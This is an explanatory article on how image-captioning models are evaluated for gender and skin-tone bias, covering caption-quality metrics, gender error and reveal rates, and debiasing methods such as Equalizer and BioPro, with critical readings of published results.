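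SPICE uses a dictionary of synonyms, so "bicycle" matches "bike". Suppose the parser finds five facts in the invented reference: a woman, a bike, a street, the woman riding the bike, and the woman going down the street. The caption with "along" matches four of the five and scores 0.8. The caption with "man" matches only the bike and the street, because the other three facts include the woman, so it scores 0.4. The caption about pedalling also scores 0.4, for matching the woman and the bike. If the parser reads the sentences correctly, SPICE ranks the best caption first and penalizes the wrong gender more than BLEU does.

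CLIPScore, from Hessel and colleagues (2021), needs no references at all. It uses CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs so that a picture and its own text get similar vectors. With $v$ for the image's vector and $t$ for the caption's,

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \cdot \max\left(\cos(v, t),\, 0\right)$$

CLIPScore doesn't need reference captions, so it is the only one of the four metrics that works directly on FACET or MIAP, which come without captions. Papers report it on different scales. Some multiply it by 100 and get scores around 75, while others get scores around 30, probably because they leave out the factor of 2.5.

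In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) measured how well these scores match human opinion. They computed rank correlations between the scores and expert ratings of captions for a set of Flickr photographs, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Metric | What it compares with the caption | Needs references | Correlation with expert ratings |
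|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Runs of up to four words | Yes | 30.8 |
| CIDEr | Runs of up to four words, with rare ones weighted up | Yes | 43.9 |
| SPICE | Objects, attributes and relations | Yes | 44.9 |
| CLIPScore | The image's vector | No | 51.5 |

None of the correlations is high. They also cover all the photographs together, so the table would not show if a metric correlated well with human ratings for pictures of one group and badly for pictures of another.

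Metrics that use references reward a model for matching the references' style, and this effect can be much larger than any gap between groups. Xiang and colleagues tested six open models in 2026, including Phi-3.5-vision. On COCO images, its captions averaged 20.7 words and scored 18.9 on BLEU-4 (times 100). With two randomly chosen example captions in the prompt, its captions became short like COCO's, averaging 10.7 words, and scored 35.8. CLIPScore, which doesn't use references, fell slightly from 33.1 to 32.1, so the captions had not become twice as good.

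BLEU changes by about 1.7 points per word of caption length, which can affect comparisons between groups. If a model that writes long captions spends one extra word on women, perhaps to describe their clothes, BLEU could show a gap of a point or two even if every word were accurate. Any quality gap should therefore be reported with the average caption length for each group.

Scores from different datasets also can't be compared directly. With a few examples in the prompt, Qwen-VL, another model in the same study, scored about 47 on COCO and between 7 and 8 on Densely Captioned Images, whose references are long and detailed. A 2-point difference between groups is therefore much larger relative to the overall score on Densely Captioned Images than on COCO.

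### Lighter and darker skin on COCO in 2021

Zhao and colleagues tested six captioners on the images in COCO-gender. They trained each model five times on COCO's training set, with a different random start each time, and scored the captions for 10,969 images that had a clear skin-tone label. FC and Att2in were older models that encoded images differently. DiscCap was Att2in with the added training goal of writing captions that distinguish an image from others. Transformer, AoANet and Oscar were newer, and Oscar had also been trained on a larger collection of image-text pairs.

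Each gap below is the score for lighter-skinned people minus the score for darker-skinned people, multiplied by 100. The margins are 95% intervals, which cover only the variation between the five training runs.

| Captioner | BLEU gap | CIDEr gap | SPICE gap | Overall CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.5 ± 0.5 | −0.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 87.2 |
| Att2in | 2.4 ± 0.4 | 2.7 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 94.2 |
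| DiscCap | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 0.6 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.2 | 71.1 |
| Transformer | 2.5 ± 0.9 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | −0.1 ± 0.3 | 97.2 |
| AoANet | 1.8 ± 0.8 | 1.9 ± 1.6 | 0.0 ± 0.2 | 116.2 |
| Oscar | 2.1 ± 0.7 | 3.0 ± 1.1 | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 120.0 |

Four of the six captioners scored somewhat higher on images of lighter-skinned people by BLEU and CIDEr. FC and DiscCap show no clear gap, and SPICE shows none for any captioner. The paper's appendix adds METEOR and ROUGE, two more metrics that compare wording, which mostly follow the same pattern with smaller numbers. It also lists Oscar's BLEU gap as 3.0 ± 1.1 instead of 2.1 ± 0.7, which looks like a copying mistake because 3.0 ± 1.1 is Oscar's CIDEr entry.

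These gaps are small. The clear CIDEr gaps are between 1.6% and 3.3% of the captioner's overall score. Oscar's overall CIDEr is almost 26 points higher than Att2in's, about nine times the gap between skin tones for either captioner.

An average gap of 2.7 points can arise in very different ways, though. Att2in's captions for darker-skinned people might all be slightly less typical in their wording. Or most of them might be as good as the captions for lighter-skinned people while one in 35 is worthless, since losing all 94 points on one caption in 35 also lowers the average by 2.7. The second situation would be much worse for a blind user.

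SPICE helps to tell the two apart. If one caption in 35 for darker-skinned people were worthless, Att2in's SPICE score of 18.4 would drop by about 0.5 for that group. The measured gap is 0.0, and the margin between training runs is only 0.1. Widespread total failures are therefore unlikely, and the difference is more probably in wording. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that the captions identify the main visual concepts equally well for both groups, but that the models' way of describing things may suit the majority better.

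A gap in caption scores between groups may come from the reference captions rather than the model. If five people describe a tennis serve, most will write "tennis", "racket" and "ball", but if they describe a crowded street market, they will mention different things in different words. The same captioner will then match fewer reference phrases for the market, even if its caption is just as good. If darker-skinned people appear more often in scenes that people describe in varied ways, BLEU and CIDEr will show a gap caused by the references.

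A simple way to test whether the captioner causes the gap is to score one of the five human captions for each image against the other four, as if a model had written it. If human captions also score about 3 points lower for darker-skinned people, the photographs and references explain the gap. If they score the same for both groups, the captioner is more likely the cause. Zhao and colleagues don't report this comparison, so their results leave both explanations open.

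A comparison with DiscCap suggests that much of Att2in's CIDEr advantage for lighter-skinned people came from stock phrases. The two models differ only in DiscCap's training goal, which pushes it away from generic captions. DiscCap scored 23 points lower on CIDEr but slightly higher on SPICE, at 18.8 against 18.4, so it got about as many facts right while using less common phrases. Its CIDEr gap between lighter- and darker-skinned people was 0.6, compared with 2.7 for Att2in. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that a model with a low CIDEr score can still treat groups fairly equally and produce captions with decent content.

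Zhao and colleagues also suggest that FC and DiscCap show no gap because their overall scores are low. Among the six captioners, those with higher CIDEr scores tend to have larger gaps, and the team warns that bias may grow as captioning improves. The link is weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.343, so a straight line through the six points accounts for about a third of the variation in the gaps. If CIDEr and the gap were unrelated, six captioners would still produce a fit at least that good about one time in five.

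The trend also depends entirely on the two captioners with the lowest CIDEr scores. Among the other four, the average gap is 2.5 for the two highest scorers (AoANet and Oscar) and 3.0 for the two lower scorers (Att2in and Transformer). These six models are poor evidence that better captioners treat groups less equally, although that was a reasonable worry in 2021.

### Flamingo and a slip in copying

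A year later, DeepMind's *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) used the same labels to evaluate a VLM with 80 billion parameters that learned new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Training the model was too expensive to repeat, so the team couldn't compare training runs as Zhao and colleagues had. Instead, they compared the CIDEr scores of individual captions between groups. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups' true average scores were equal.

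| Comparison | Examples in the prompt | First group's CIDEr | Second group's CIDEr | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | None (zero-shot) | 89.9 | 87.0 | +2.9 | 0.52 |
| Women minus men | 32 | 117.2 | 114.2 | +3.0 | 0.54 |
| Darker minus lighter skin | None (zero-shot) | 95.5 | 86.4 | +9.1 | 0.25 |
| Darker minus lighter skin | 32 | 112.8 | 115.2 | −2.5 | 0.76 |

The scores in this table are multiplied by 100, like those from 2021. Alayrac and colleagues print them without that step, so 9.1 points appears in their paper as +0.091. (The last gap is off by 0.1 from the two averages beside it, presumably because of rounding.)

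No difference is statistically significant. Alayrac and colleagues call the results encouraging but warn that a larger sample might still reveal a gap. The warning deserves more weight, because the p-values imply a margin of error of about 16 points in either direction for skin tone and about 9 for gender. A gap of 3 points, like the ones from 2021, would have been too small to detect. Even the zero-shot difference of 9.1 points in favour of darker-skinned people, three times as large as any difference in the 2021 results, was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

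With 32 examples in the prompt, the score rose by 29 points for lighter-skinned people and by 17 for darker-skinned people, which reversed the gap. A model can pick up the style of COCO's captions from examples, among other things. If that style fits the references for lighter-skinned people better, their score should rise more. The margins of error are so wide that the change could also be due to chance.

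The table in which Alayrac and colleagues published these figures misreports two gaps from the 2021 study, which it includes for comparison. It lists darker minus lighter gaps of +0.0019 for the captioner AoANet and +0.0030 for Oscar. Zhao and colleagues had measured lighter minus darker gaps of 1.9 and 3.0 points, after multiplying by 100, so the entries should be −0.019 and −0.030. The printed values would result from dividing by 1,000 instead of 100 and not reversing the subtraction. The overall scores in the same rows, 1.198 and 1.278, also differ from those in the 2021 study (1.162 and 1.200), so they probably came from elsewhere.

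In the printed table, the older captioners had almost no gap, and it slightly favoured darker-skinned people. Flamingo's gap with 32 examples was about ten times as large and favoured lighter-skinned people. With the correct values, all three models have gaps of 2 to 3 points in favour of lighter-skinned people, although Flamingo's could easily be due to chance.

### Other developers and current models

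Two 2023 papers on Google's models include fairness tests of captions, but these tests don't measure caption quality. *PaLI-X* (2023) describes a VLM with 55 billion parameters and reports an overall CIDEr of 149.2 on COCO, without breaking the score down by group. Its main fairness test uses Perspective API, a text toxicity classifier, to rate captions generated for FairFace images. FairFace has no reference captions, so this test could not use BLEU, CIDEr or SPICE.

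Very few captions scored above the paper's toxicity threshold of 0.8. The share ranged from zero for people labelled Middle Eastern to 0.39% for people labelled white, and from zero to 0.31% across age bands. The groups differed more below the threshold. When the team repeated the test on MIAP, 72% of captions for children under three scored between 0.2 and 0.8, compared with 34% for adults aged 20 to 59. This difference is hard to interpret because the classifier reads the caption without seeing the picture, which the paper warns can lead to false alarms.

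Another test in *PaLI-X* used MIAP photographs of a single person and asked the model whether there was a person in the image. The model wrongly answered no for 0.53% of people labeled feminine and 0.85% of those labeled masculine. On the ten-tone Monk scale, the error rate was 0.47% for tone 3 and 1.53% for tone 4. The model made no errors on the four darkest tones, but those groups included only 110 people in total. A model with a true error rate of 1.5% would still get all 110 right about one time in five.

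The team also gave the model celebrity photographs with an occupation as the start of the caption, and measured the probability the model assigned to the text. Most occupations were more probable for men, though the exceptions included "secretary". This tests for stereotypes, and a model could fail it while describing everyone equally well.

*PaLI-3 Vision Language Models* (2023) followed the same procedure for a smaller model and found similarly low toxicity in every group, after dropping groups with fewer than 20 examples. Low toxicity is desirable, but it doesn't show that captions are equally good across groups. A model could describe every member of one group as "a person standing in a room" and everyone else carefully, and toxicity would still be low for every group.

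Xiang and colleagues compared caption quality by gender for six open VLMs in use today, including InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. On both COCO and Densely Captioned Images, the differences in BLEU-4 and CLIPScore between men and women were near zero and followed no pattern. Flamingo's differences by gender were also small. Xiang and colleagues didn't compare captions by skin tone, so their results can't show whether the 2021 skin-tone gap in small captioners persists in VLMs.

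### When the metric itself is biased

A quality gap near zero is reassuring only if the metric treats the two groups alike, and there is reason to doubt that CLIPScore does. To test this, Qiu and colleagues collected 92,049 photographs of men and women, mostly by searching the web, each showing one of 88 professions, 52 activities or 39 objects. For each photograph, they wrote two captions from a template, such as "a woman who is reading" and "a man who is reading". A metric is right about a photograph if it scores the caption with the correct gender higher. They called one of these concepts biased if the metric was right significantly more often for one gender than for the other.

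CLIPScore was biased on 55% of the concepts, compared with about 5% expected by chance. It identified the right caption more reliably for women when the concept was "washing", "necklace" or "makeup artist", and for men when it was "praying", "miner" or "basketball".

Suppose that CLIPScore scores the correct caption above one with the wrong gender for 99% of male miners and 80% of female miners (invented figures). A captioner that calls every miner a man is then wrong about every woman, but for a fifth of the women, the wrong caption scores at least as high as the correct one would have. The average score therefore misses part of the harm to women.

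BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE showed no bias on any of the concepts, but the design of the test guaranteed that result. The reference was always the correct caption with "a photo of" in front, so the correct caption had to overlap with it more than the incorrect one did. Some real references use "person" or "skier" instead, and neither gender word matches those.

In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues used real captions from FIBER, a 2022 captioning model. They found captions in which FIBER had confused "man" and "woman", and swapped the word. On COCO, the corrected captions scored much higher than the originals on every metric that uses references, but slightly lower on CLIPScore.

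| Metric (times 100) | Wrong gender | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 35.3 | 47.0 |
| CIDEr | 132.2 | 147.0 |
| SPICE | 19.3 | 24.5 |
| CLIPScore | 76.3 | 76.2 |

On the team's own photographs, the uncorrected caption got a higher CLIPScore than the corrected one in 53.7% of cases. A developer choosing between two captioners by CLIPScore would have had no reason to pick the one that gets people's gender right.

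The table also shows why a quality gap can't be used to measure how often a model gets gender wrong, even with the better metrics. Correcting the gender raised CIDEr by about 15 points per caption. Suppose a model gets women's gender wrong 5 percentage points more often than men's, which would be a serious failing. The women's average would drop by 5% of 15 points, or about 0.7, which is smaller than most of the margins of error in the 2021 study.

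A biased metric does more damage when developers use it for training. Qiu and colleagues trained FIBER further with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward captions more likely, using CLIPScore as the reward. The gender error rate rose from 6.3% to 6.8% on the team's photographs, apparently with neutral captions counted as correct. On COCO it rose from 1.4% to 1.6%, which is within the margin of error. With CIDEr as the reward, it fell to 1.2% on COCO. These changes are small, but CLIPScore improved during the training that used it as the reward, so a developer who tracked only that score would have missed any increase in gender errors.

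The team's remedy is to add CLIPScore and CIDEr. The sum correlates with expert ratings better than either metric alone (53.8, against 51.5 for CLIPScore and 43.9 for CIDEr), and using SPICE instead of CIDEr raises the correlation to 55.1. The sum with CIDEr showed no biased concepts, although the templates again made that result easy to get. The sum also requires reference captions, and CLIPScore's main attraction for datasets like FACET and MIAP was that it didn't need them.

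Even if CLIPScore never confused men with women, it could distort a comparison, because CLIP may be better at matching images with accurate text for some groups than for others. The scores would then differ between groups whose captions were equally good. A retrieval test by Garcia and colleagues bears on this. For each of the 4,614 images in PHASE's validation set, CLIP ranked all the captions in the set by the same cosine similarity that CLIPScore uses. The model chose from existing captions and didn't write any. The table shows the share of images whose own caption ranked first or in the top ten.

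| Group | Images | Own caption first | Own caption in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies and children | 350 | 44.0% | 74.0% |
| Young adults | 1,349 | 30.4% | 60.9% |
| Adults | 1,509 | 27.3% | 55.9% |
| Seniors | 128 | 44.5% | 71.1% |
| Men | 1,950 | 32.0% | 63.1% |
| Women | 1,617 | 30.6% | 59.1% |
| Lighter skin | 3,166 | 30.2% | 59.9% |
| Darker skin | 318 | 31.1% | 62.3% |

Caption quality differs by far the most between age groups, with adults getting the worst captions. Captions are slightly better for men than for women, and slightly better for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people. The ranking of ethnic groups changes with the number of captions considered. Garcia and colleagues repeated the test with groups of equal size and reached the same conclusions.

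Children probably score higher on retrieval because their captions are more distinctive. A caption containing "baby" fits only a few of the pictures, while "actor attends the premiere" fits hundreds. Adults' captions resemble one another more, so the correct one ranks first less often even if CLIP represents adults well. High retrieval scores for children therefore don't imply that a captioner would describe them better. The small advantage for darker-skinned people also doesn't contradict the CIDEr gap from COCO, because the two tests use different images, references and tasks.

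The human captions in COCO-gender and PHASE again provide a control for comparing groups by CLIPScore. If the human captions score 1 point lower for women than for men, a model with the same 1-point gap produces captions that are no worse for women, relative to men, than the human captions.

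## Counting wrong and missing gender words

A wrong gender barely changes a quality score, so researchers who want to find gender errors count the words themselves. For each group, they sort the captions into those with the right gender ($C$ captions), those with the wrong one ($W$) and neutral captions, which have no gender word ($U$). The reveal rate is the share of captions that mention gender at all:

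$$R = \frac{C + W}{C + W + U}$$

The gender error rate has two versions. The first counts neutral captions as correct, and the second leaves them out:

$$E_{\text{all}} = \frac{W}{C + W + U} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{gendered}} = \frac{W}{C + W}$$

The choice between them can determine whether a model looks fair. Suppose a model captions 100 photographs of men and 100 of women. It names a gender for 90 of the men and 50 of the women, and makes three mistakes in each group.

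| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Captions that name a gender | 90 | 50 |
| Captions with the wrong gender | 3 | 3 |
| Reveal rate | 90% | 50% |
| Error rate, neutral captions counted as correct | 3% | 3% |
| Error rate among captions that name a gender | 3.3% | 6% |

The model gets the gender wrong for 3% of both men and women under the first version, but it is wrong almost twice as often for women under the second, which counts only captions that use a gender word. The second rate equals the first divided by the reveal rate, so if the reveal rates differ, groups with equal rates under one version have unequal rates under the other.

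A model can get a low error rate under either version by avoiding gender words. If it writes "person" for everybody, its $E_{\text{all}}$ is zero. If it uses gender words only for the five easiest women in a hundred, its $E_{\text{gendered}}$ may be zero, although its captions omit the gender of the other 95. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing all three counts for each group, so that anyone can calculate either rate.

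### Finding the gender words

A program usually sorts the captions by checking them against two word lists. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, used seven words for each gender: "woman", "women", "girl", "sister", "daughter", "wife" and "girlfriend", and their male counterparts. "Man" and "woman" alone account for more than 60% of the gender words in COCO. A caption with words from only one list counts as that gender, and a caption with no match counts as neutral. Captions with words from both lists need a separate rule. Xiang and colleagues, for example, treated them as errors.

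Gaps in a word list can create a difference between groups. Tang's list has no "lady", so "a lady with an umbrella" would count as neutral. If a model often wrote "lady" for women but nearly always "man" for men, the women's reveal rate would come out too low. The list also lacks pronouns. That probably mattered little for ten-word captions, but a VLM can write a paragraph that starts with "a person" and later mentions "his jacket". Matching words to a list also doesn't show who they refer to. "A player waves to a woman in the crowd" would count as female whoever the player is, which is one reason to test on photographs of a single person.

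### How captioners inferred gender from the scene

Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, found that a captioner got gender wrong far more often for women than for men. They further trained the Show and Tell captioner on COCO photographs whose captions mention "man" or "woman" but never both, a set with about three men per woman. The captioner then got the gender wrong for 34.1% of the women in the test photographs and 4.2% of the men, with neutral captions counted as correct.

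The team suspected that the captioner inferred gender from the surroundings. When a motorcycle was in the picture, human captions used male words for 40% of the people they mentioned, while the captioner did so for 81%. With umbrellas, the share of female words was 40% in the human captions and 64% in the captioner's. The team also covered one small square of each photograph at a time to see which square mattered most for the word "man" or "woman". In photographs of men, that square was on the person 40% of the time, compared with 17.5% for a random point, so the strongest cue was more often elsewhere in the scene.

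To change this, Burns and colleagues added two terms to the training loss. The first works on photographs without the person. COCO includes the outline of each person, and the team filled that outline with the picture's average colour. They then looked at the point in the caption where the human writer had put "man" or "woman". With the person gone, neither word should have an advantage, so the Appearance Confusion Loss is the difference between their probabilities on the altered image $I'$:

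$$L_{\text{AC}} = \left|\, p(\text{woman} \mid I') - p(\text{man} \mid I') \,\right|$$

If the model still gives "man" a probability of 0.7 and "woman" 0.1 because of the snowboard, the penalty is 0.6. The penalty is zero when the two words are equally probable, including when both have zero probability because "person" has a probability of 1.

That term alone could leave the model unsure of everyone's gender. The second term, the Confident Loss, therefore uses the original photograph $I$. If the human caption has "woman", the loss is

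$$L_{\text{Con}} = \frac{p(\text{man} \mid I)}{p(\text{woman} \mid I) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For "man", the two words swap places. With probabilities of 0.2 for "man", 0.5 for "woman" and 0.3 for "person", the loss is 0.4. It would also be 0.4 with 0.02, 0.05 and 0.93. The ratio thus rewards the model for telling men from women without pushing it away from "person". The full training loss adds both terms to the ordinary one, with a weight of 10 on the first:

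$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + 10\, L_{\text{AC}} + L_{\text{Con}}$$

Burns and colleagues called the resulting model Equalizer and compared it with two simpler remedies. One repeated photographs of women during training until there were as many as of men, and the other weighted errors on gender words ten times as heavily. The table shows the percentage of captions with the right gender, the wrong gender or no gender.

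| Training | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: none | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 47.7 | 33.8 | 18.5 | 75.9 | 4.4 | 19.7 |
| Gender words weighted by 10 | 60.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 87.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Equalizer | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

Equalizing the number of photographs of women and men hardly helped, probably because it leaves the links between gender and objects in place. If most photographs with umbrellas show women, repeating all the photographs of women doesn't change that. Giving gender words extra weight mostly made the captioner use more of them, both correctly and incorrectly.

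Equalizer cut the errors on women by 21 percentage points. Correct captions for women rose by 11 points and neutral ones by 10, so about half of the improvement came from using neutral words instead of naming a gender. Correct captions for men fell by 16 points, and almost all of these became neutral. Among captions that name a gender, the error rate fell from 42% to 18% for women but rose from 5.3% to 7.2% for men. Equalizer is still a large improvement overall, but its captions are less useful to readers who want to know that a picture shows a man.

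A reader who can't see the picture also needs to know how often a gender word in a caption is wrong. If there were exactly three men per woman, 13% of the ordinary captioner's male captions would describe a woman, and 22% of its female captions would describe a man. The captioner misgenders women at eight times the rate it misgenders men, but "woman" is still the less reliable word because there are three times as many men to misgender.

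The overall error rate also depends on the mix of men and women. Equalizer reduced it from the ordinary captioner's 12.8% to 7.0% on the original mix, and from 19.3% to 8.1% on a test set with 500 photographs of each gender. The average of the ordinary captioner's error rates for women and men is 19.2%, so the larger share of women in the second set explains the whole increase from 12.8% to 19.3%.

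Results by object show how a stereotype can hide errors. The ordinary captioner was wrong on 30% of photographs with umbrellas and 28% of those with kitchens, but on only 2.8% of those with skateboards. Most skateboarders in the set are men, so a captioner that calls every skateboarder a man is nearly always right. On snowboards, the object in the paper's title, Equalizer's error rate was slightly higher than the ordinary captioner's (8.1% against 7.3%). The difference could be noise, but Equalizer's average improvement doesn't extend to every scene.

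Equalizer also still used the scene. When the team erased the people from the test photographs, its captions still mentioned men twice as often as women. The other versions had ratios of 2.9 or more. Some of this may come from the filled outlines, which preserve the shape of a skirt or long hair.

### A test set without the usual clues

A captioner that infers gender from objects gets away with it when the test photographs have the same stereotypes as the training photographs. Tang and colleagues built a test set to prevent this. For each of COCO's 80 kinds of object, they computed a bias ratio:

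$$\frac{\text{images of the object with men}}{\text{images of the object with men} + \text{images of the object with women}}$$

In the training photographs, the ratio averaged 0.65, and 90% of the objects appeared more often with men. A program then selected 500 pictures of women and 500 of men from COCO's usual test photographs so that each object appeared about equally often with both. This lowered the average ratio to 0.52. Each photograph shows one person, whose gender label comes from the human captions. Three people checked 400 of the labels and confirmed 92% of those for women and 95% of those for men. In most of the pictures whose labels they didn't confirm, the gender was unclear and the caption writers themselves seem to have relied on the scene.

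The table has five of the captioners that the team tested. Neutral captions count as correct.

| Captioner | CIDEr | Error on usual test set | Error on new test set | Women wrong (new set) | Men wrong (new set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 95.8 | 9.7% | 12.6% | 14.8% | 10.3% |
| Att | 95.1 | 6.7% | 15.6% | 25.1% | 4.4% |
| AdapAtt | 98.2 | 5.5% | 15.3% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Att2in | 102.0 | 8.3% | 11.4% | 16.3% | 6.5% |
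| NBT | 105.1 | 5.1% | 6.8% | 9.3% | 4.3% |

AdapAtt had one of the lowest gender error rates on the usual test set but one of the highest on the new one, where it misgendered more than a quarter of the women. Its CIDEr score did not reflect this problem. Att, AdapAtt and Att2in use attention, which lets a captioner weight different parts of the picture for each word. Tang and colleagues suggest that attention also makes it easier to learn misleading links with objects. NBT, which had the lowest error rate, also uses an object detector.

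Averaged over the seven captioners with ordinary training, the error rate rose from 7.8% on the usual test set to 12.0% on the new one. Tang and colleagues attribute the increase to bias that the usual test set had hidden. But the new set also has a larger share of women, as well as weaker links between gender and objects. The captioners' average error on it was 16.9% for women and 6.8% for men. With three men per woman, the ratio the team gives for COCO, those rates would produce an overall error of about 9.3%. So more than half of the increase may come from the larger share of women, and the rest from the weaker links to objects.

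The team also trained four captioners further with CIDEr as the reward. For three of them, errors on women rose by an average of 5.1 percentage points. The fourth, LRCN, made fewer errors on women and more on men. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of reward slightly reduced gender errors on COCO. Rewarding CIDEr therefore has no consistent effect on gender errors.

Tang's own remedy also removes evidence from the picture, but it doesn't need outlines of people. The captioner writes a caption, and the program records which parts of the image had the most weight for the gender word. The program then blanks out those parts and trains the captioner to use a gender-neutral word when describing what is left. If the blanked part was a laptop, the captioner can no longer describe the laptop, and the training loss goes up. The captioner can keep the loss low only by basing the gender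 word on the person.

With this training, Att's error rate on women fell from 25.1% to 16.9%, and its error rate on men stayed at about 4%. Adding outlines of people for a tenth of the photographs lowered the error rate on women further, to 13.1%. The team also made a harder test by dividing COCO again so that the test photographs had unusual combinations, such as women with skateboards. On this test, the remedy reduced the error rate on women from 28.3% to 18.0% but more than doubled the rate on men, from 4.9% to 10.7%.

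### Photographs in which gender is unclear

Burns and Tang both took their gender labels from captions, so every test photograph has a gender that is treated as correct. When nobody can tell a person's gender from the photograph, any gender word is a guess, so these photographs need a different standard. Lin and colleagues built the distinction between clear and unclear gender into BioPro, a method from December 2025 for reducing such guesses without new training. COCO has 3,410 photographs in which annotators were unsure of the person's gender and 10,780 in which it was clear. The team used half of each for testing.

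BioPro starts with 5,000 pairs of synthetic pictures that are nearly identical except for the person's gender. The difference between a VLM's internal representations of the two pictures in a pair is mostly about gender. From all these differences, the method extracts the few directions that account for most of the variation and stores them as the columns of a matrix $U$. It then removes those directions from the representation $h$ of a new photograph:

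$$h' = (I - UU^{\top})\,h$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. If a representation had only two numbers, the first for gender and the second for everything else, $(3, 5)$ would become $(0, 5)$. Photographs where gender is clear tend to have larger values along the gender directions, so BioPro does not alter a photograph if its value exceeds a threshold.

To score the result, Lin and colleagues compute the share of captions with a gender word separately for unclear photographs ($B_u$) and clear ones ($B_c$). Both are reveal rates, although the team calls them bias rates. The composite bias rate combines them:

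$$\text{CBR} = \sqrt{B_u^2 + \left(B_c - B_c^{\text{original}}\right)^2}$$

A method scores well if it removes gender words from captions of unclear photographs and keeps the original model's rate of gender words on clear ones. The team compared BioPro with two prompts that told the model not to assign a gender when it was ambiguous. The table includes the prompt that removed more guesses. All figures are percentages, and lower composite rates are better.

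| Model and method | Gender word, unclear photographs | Gender word, clear photographs | Composite bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 36.2 | 80.3 | 36.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, instruction in the prompt | 16.3 | 54.9 | 30.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 | 25.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, original | 15.9 | 72.6 | 15.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, instruction in the prompt | 7.1 | 38.7 | 34.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, BioPro | 12.3 | 64.1 | 14.9 |

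BioPro has the best composite rate for both models, but the gain on LLaVA-NeXT is only about one point. The composite rate also understates how many clear photographs lose a gender word, because the test set has three times as many clear photographs as unclear ones. The percentages imply that about 225 unclear and 620 clear photographs lost a gender word with LLaVA-1.5, and about 60 and 460 with LLaVA-NeXT. A plain instruction removed more guesses than BioPro did, so a developer who cares most about avoiding guesses might still prefer the instruction.

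The composite rate counts any gender word, right or wrong, so a model that called every clearly visible woman a man would not be penalized. The rate therefore has to be read alongside a gender error rate. LIBRA, an older method for reducing gender bias, did badly even on the composite rate, because it raised the share of guesses on unclear photographs from 36% to 64% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 16% to 69% for LLaVA-NeXT.

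### Three chatbots describe fashion photographs

Villalba-Osés, Muñoz-García and Consuegra-Ayala (2025), in *Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning*, tested the commercial products GPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok, rather than small open models like LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. They asked each one, in Spanish, to describe the person in 50 fashion photographs, half from a "men" category and half from a "women" category. Human annotators read the captions. This makes sense in Spanish because the word "persona" is grammatically feminine whoever it refers to, and adjectives have to agree with it, so a program that looked for feminine forms would find many that don't indicate the person's gender.

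Each product described each photograph twice. The team merged the two captions into one result, using the gendered caption when the other was neutral. This makes the reveal rates higher than they would be for single captions. The table gives numbers of photographs.

| Product | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: none | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
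| Copilot | 9 | 0 | 16 | 13 | 3 | 9 |
| Grok | 23 | 0 | 2 | 22 | 0 | 3 |

The team gave Copilot a different prompt from the other products. Copilot always answered the neutral prompt with neutral captions, so the team asked it to describe "the man or woman" in the picture. Half of its results were still neutral. Its lower reveal rate is therefore real, and would have been even lower with the neutral prompt. Its three errors are harder to compare with those of the other products because its prompt pushed it towards naming a gender.

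Copilot named a gender for 16 men and only nine women, and all three of its errors were on men. Its error rate for men is 12% if neutral captions count as correct and 19% if they are excluded. Both rates are imprecise because they are based on so few errors.

In four photographs, the annotators thought the person's look went against the stereotype for their gender. GPT-4o and Grok each described the person in gender-neutral terms in three of these four, but in only two of the 43 photographs where look and gender matched. If neutral captions occurred at random, a difference this large would appear about once in 400 tries. Clothes and hair therefore seem to affect whether these products mention gender. GPT-4o's only error was on the one woman with a masculine look.

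Fashion photographs are an easy test in most other respects. They are usually clear and well lit, and most of these people wore clothes typically sold to their gender. Low error rates here are weak evidence that a model would do well on distant figures on ski slopes.

### Tests that force a choice between "his" and "her"

Neutral captions complicate every comparison so far, and some researchers design their tests to avoid them. *VISOGENDER* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) contains 690 photographs of people in 23 occupations, balanced by perceived gender. Some show a person alone with an object, and the matching caption is "The doctor and her stethoscope" or the same with "his". Others include a second person, as in "The doctor and her patient". If the two people appear to have different genders, the model has to work out which one is the doctor as well as recognise the doctor's gender.

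In this test, researchers give a captioning model the photograph and the opening words of a caption, up to "and", rather than having it write the caption. They compare the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word, and the more probable one counts as the model's answer. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and the gender gap is the accuracy for men minus the accuracy for women.

This fixes the reveal rate at 100% for both groups, so the two versions of the error rate are identical and no model can improve its score by writing "person". But it produces errors that a user would never see. Suppose a model gives "his" a probability of 0.02, "her" 0.01 and "their" 0.6 for a photograph of a female doctor. The test records a wrong answer, although the model would probably have written "their". In a free caption, the model could also leave out the pronoun and write "a doctor with a stethoscope".

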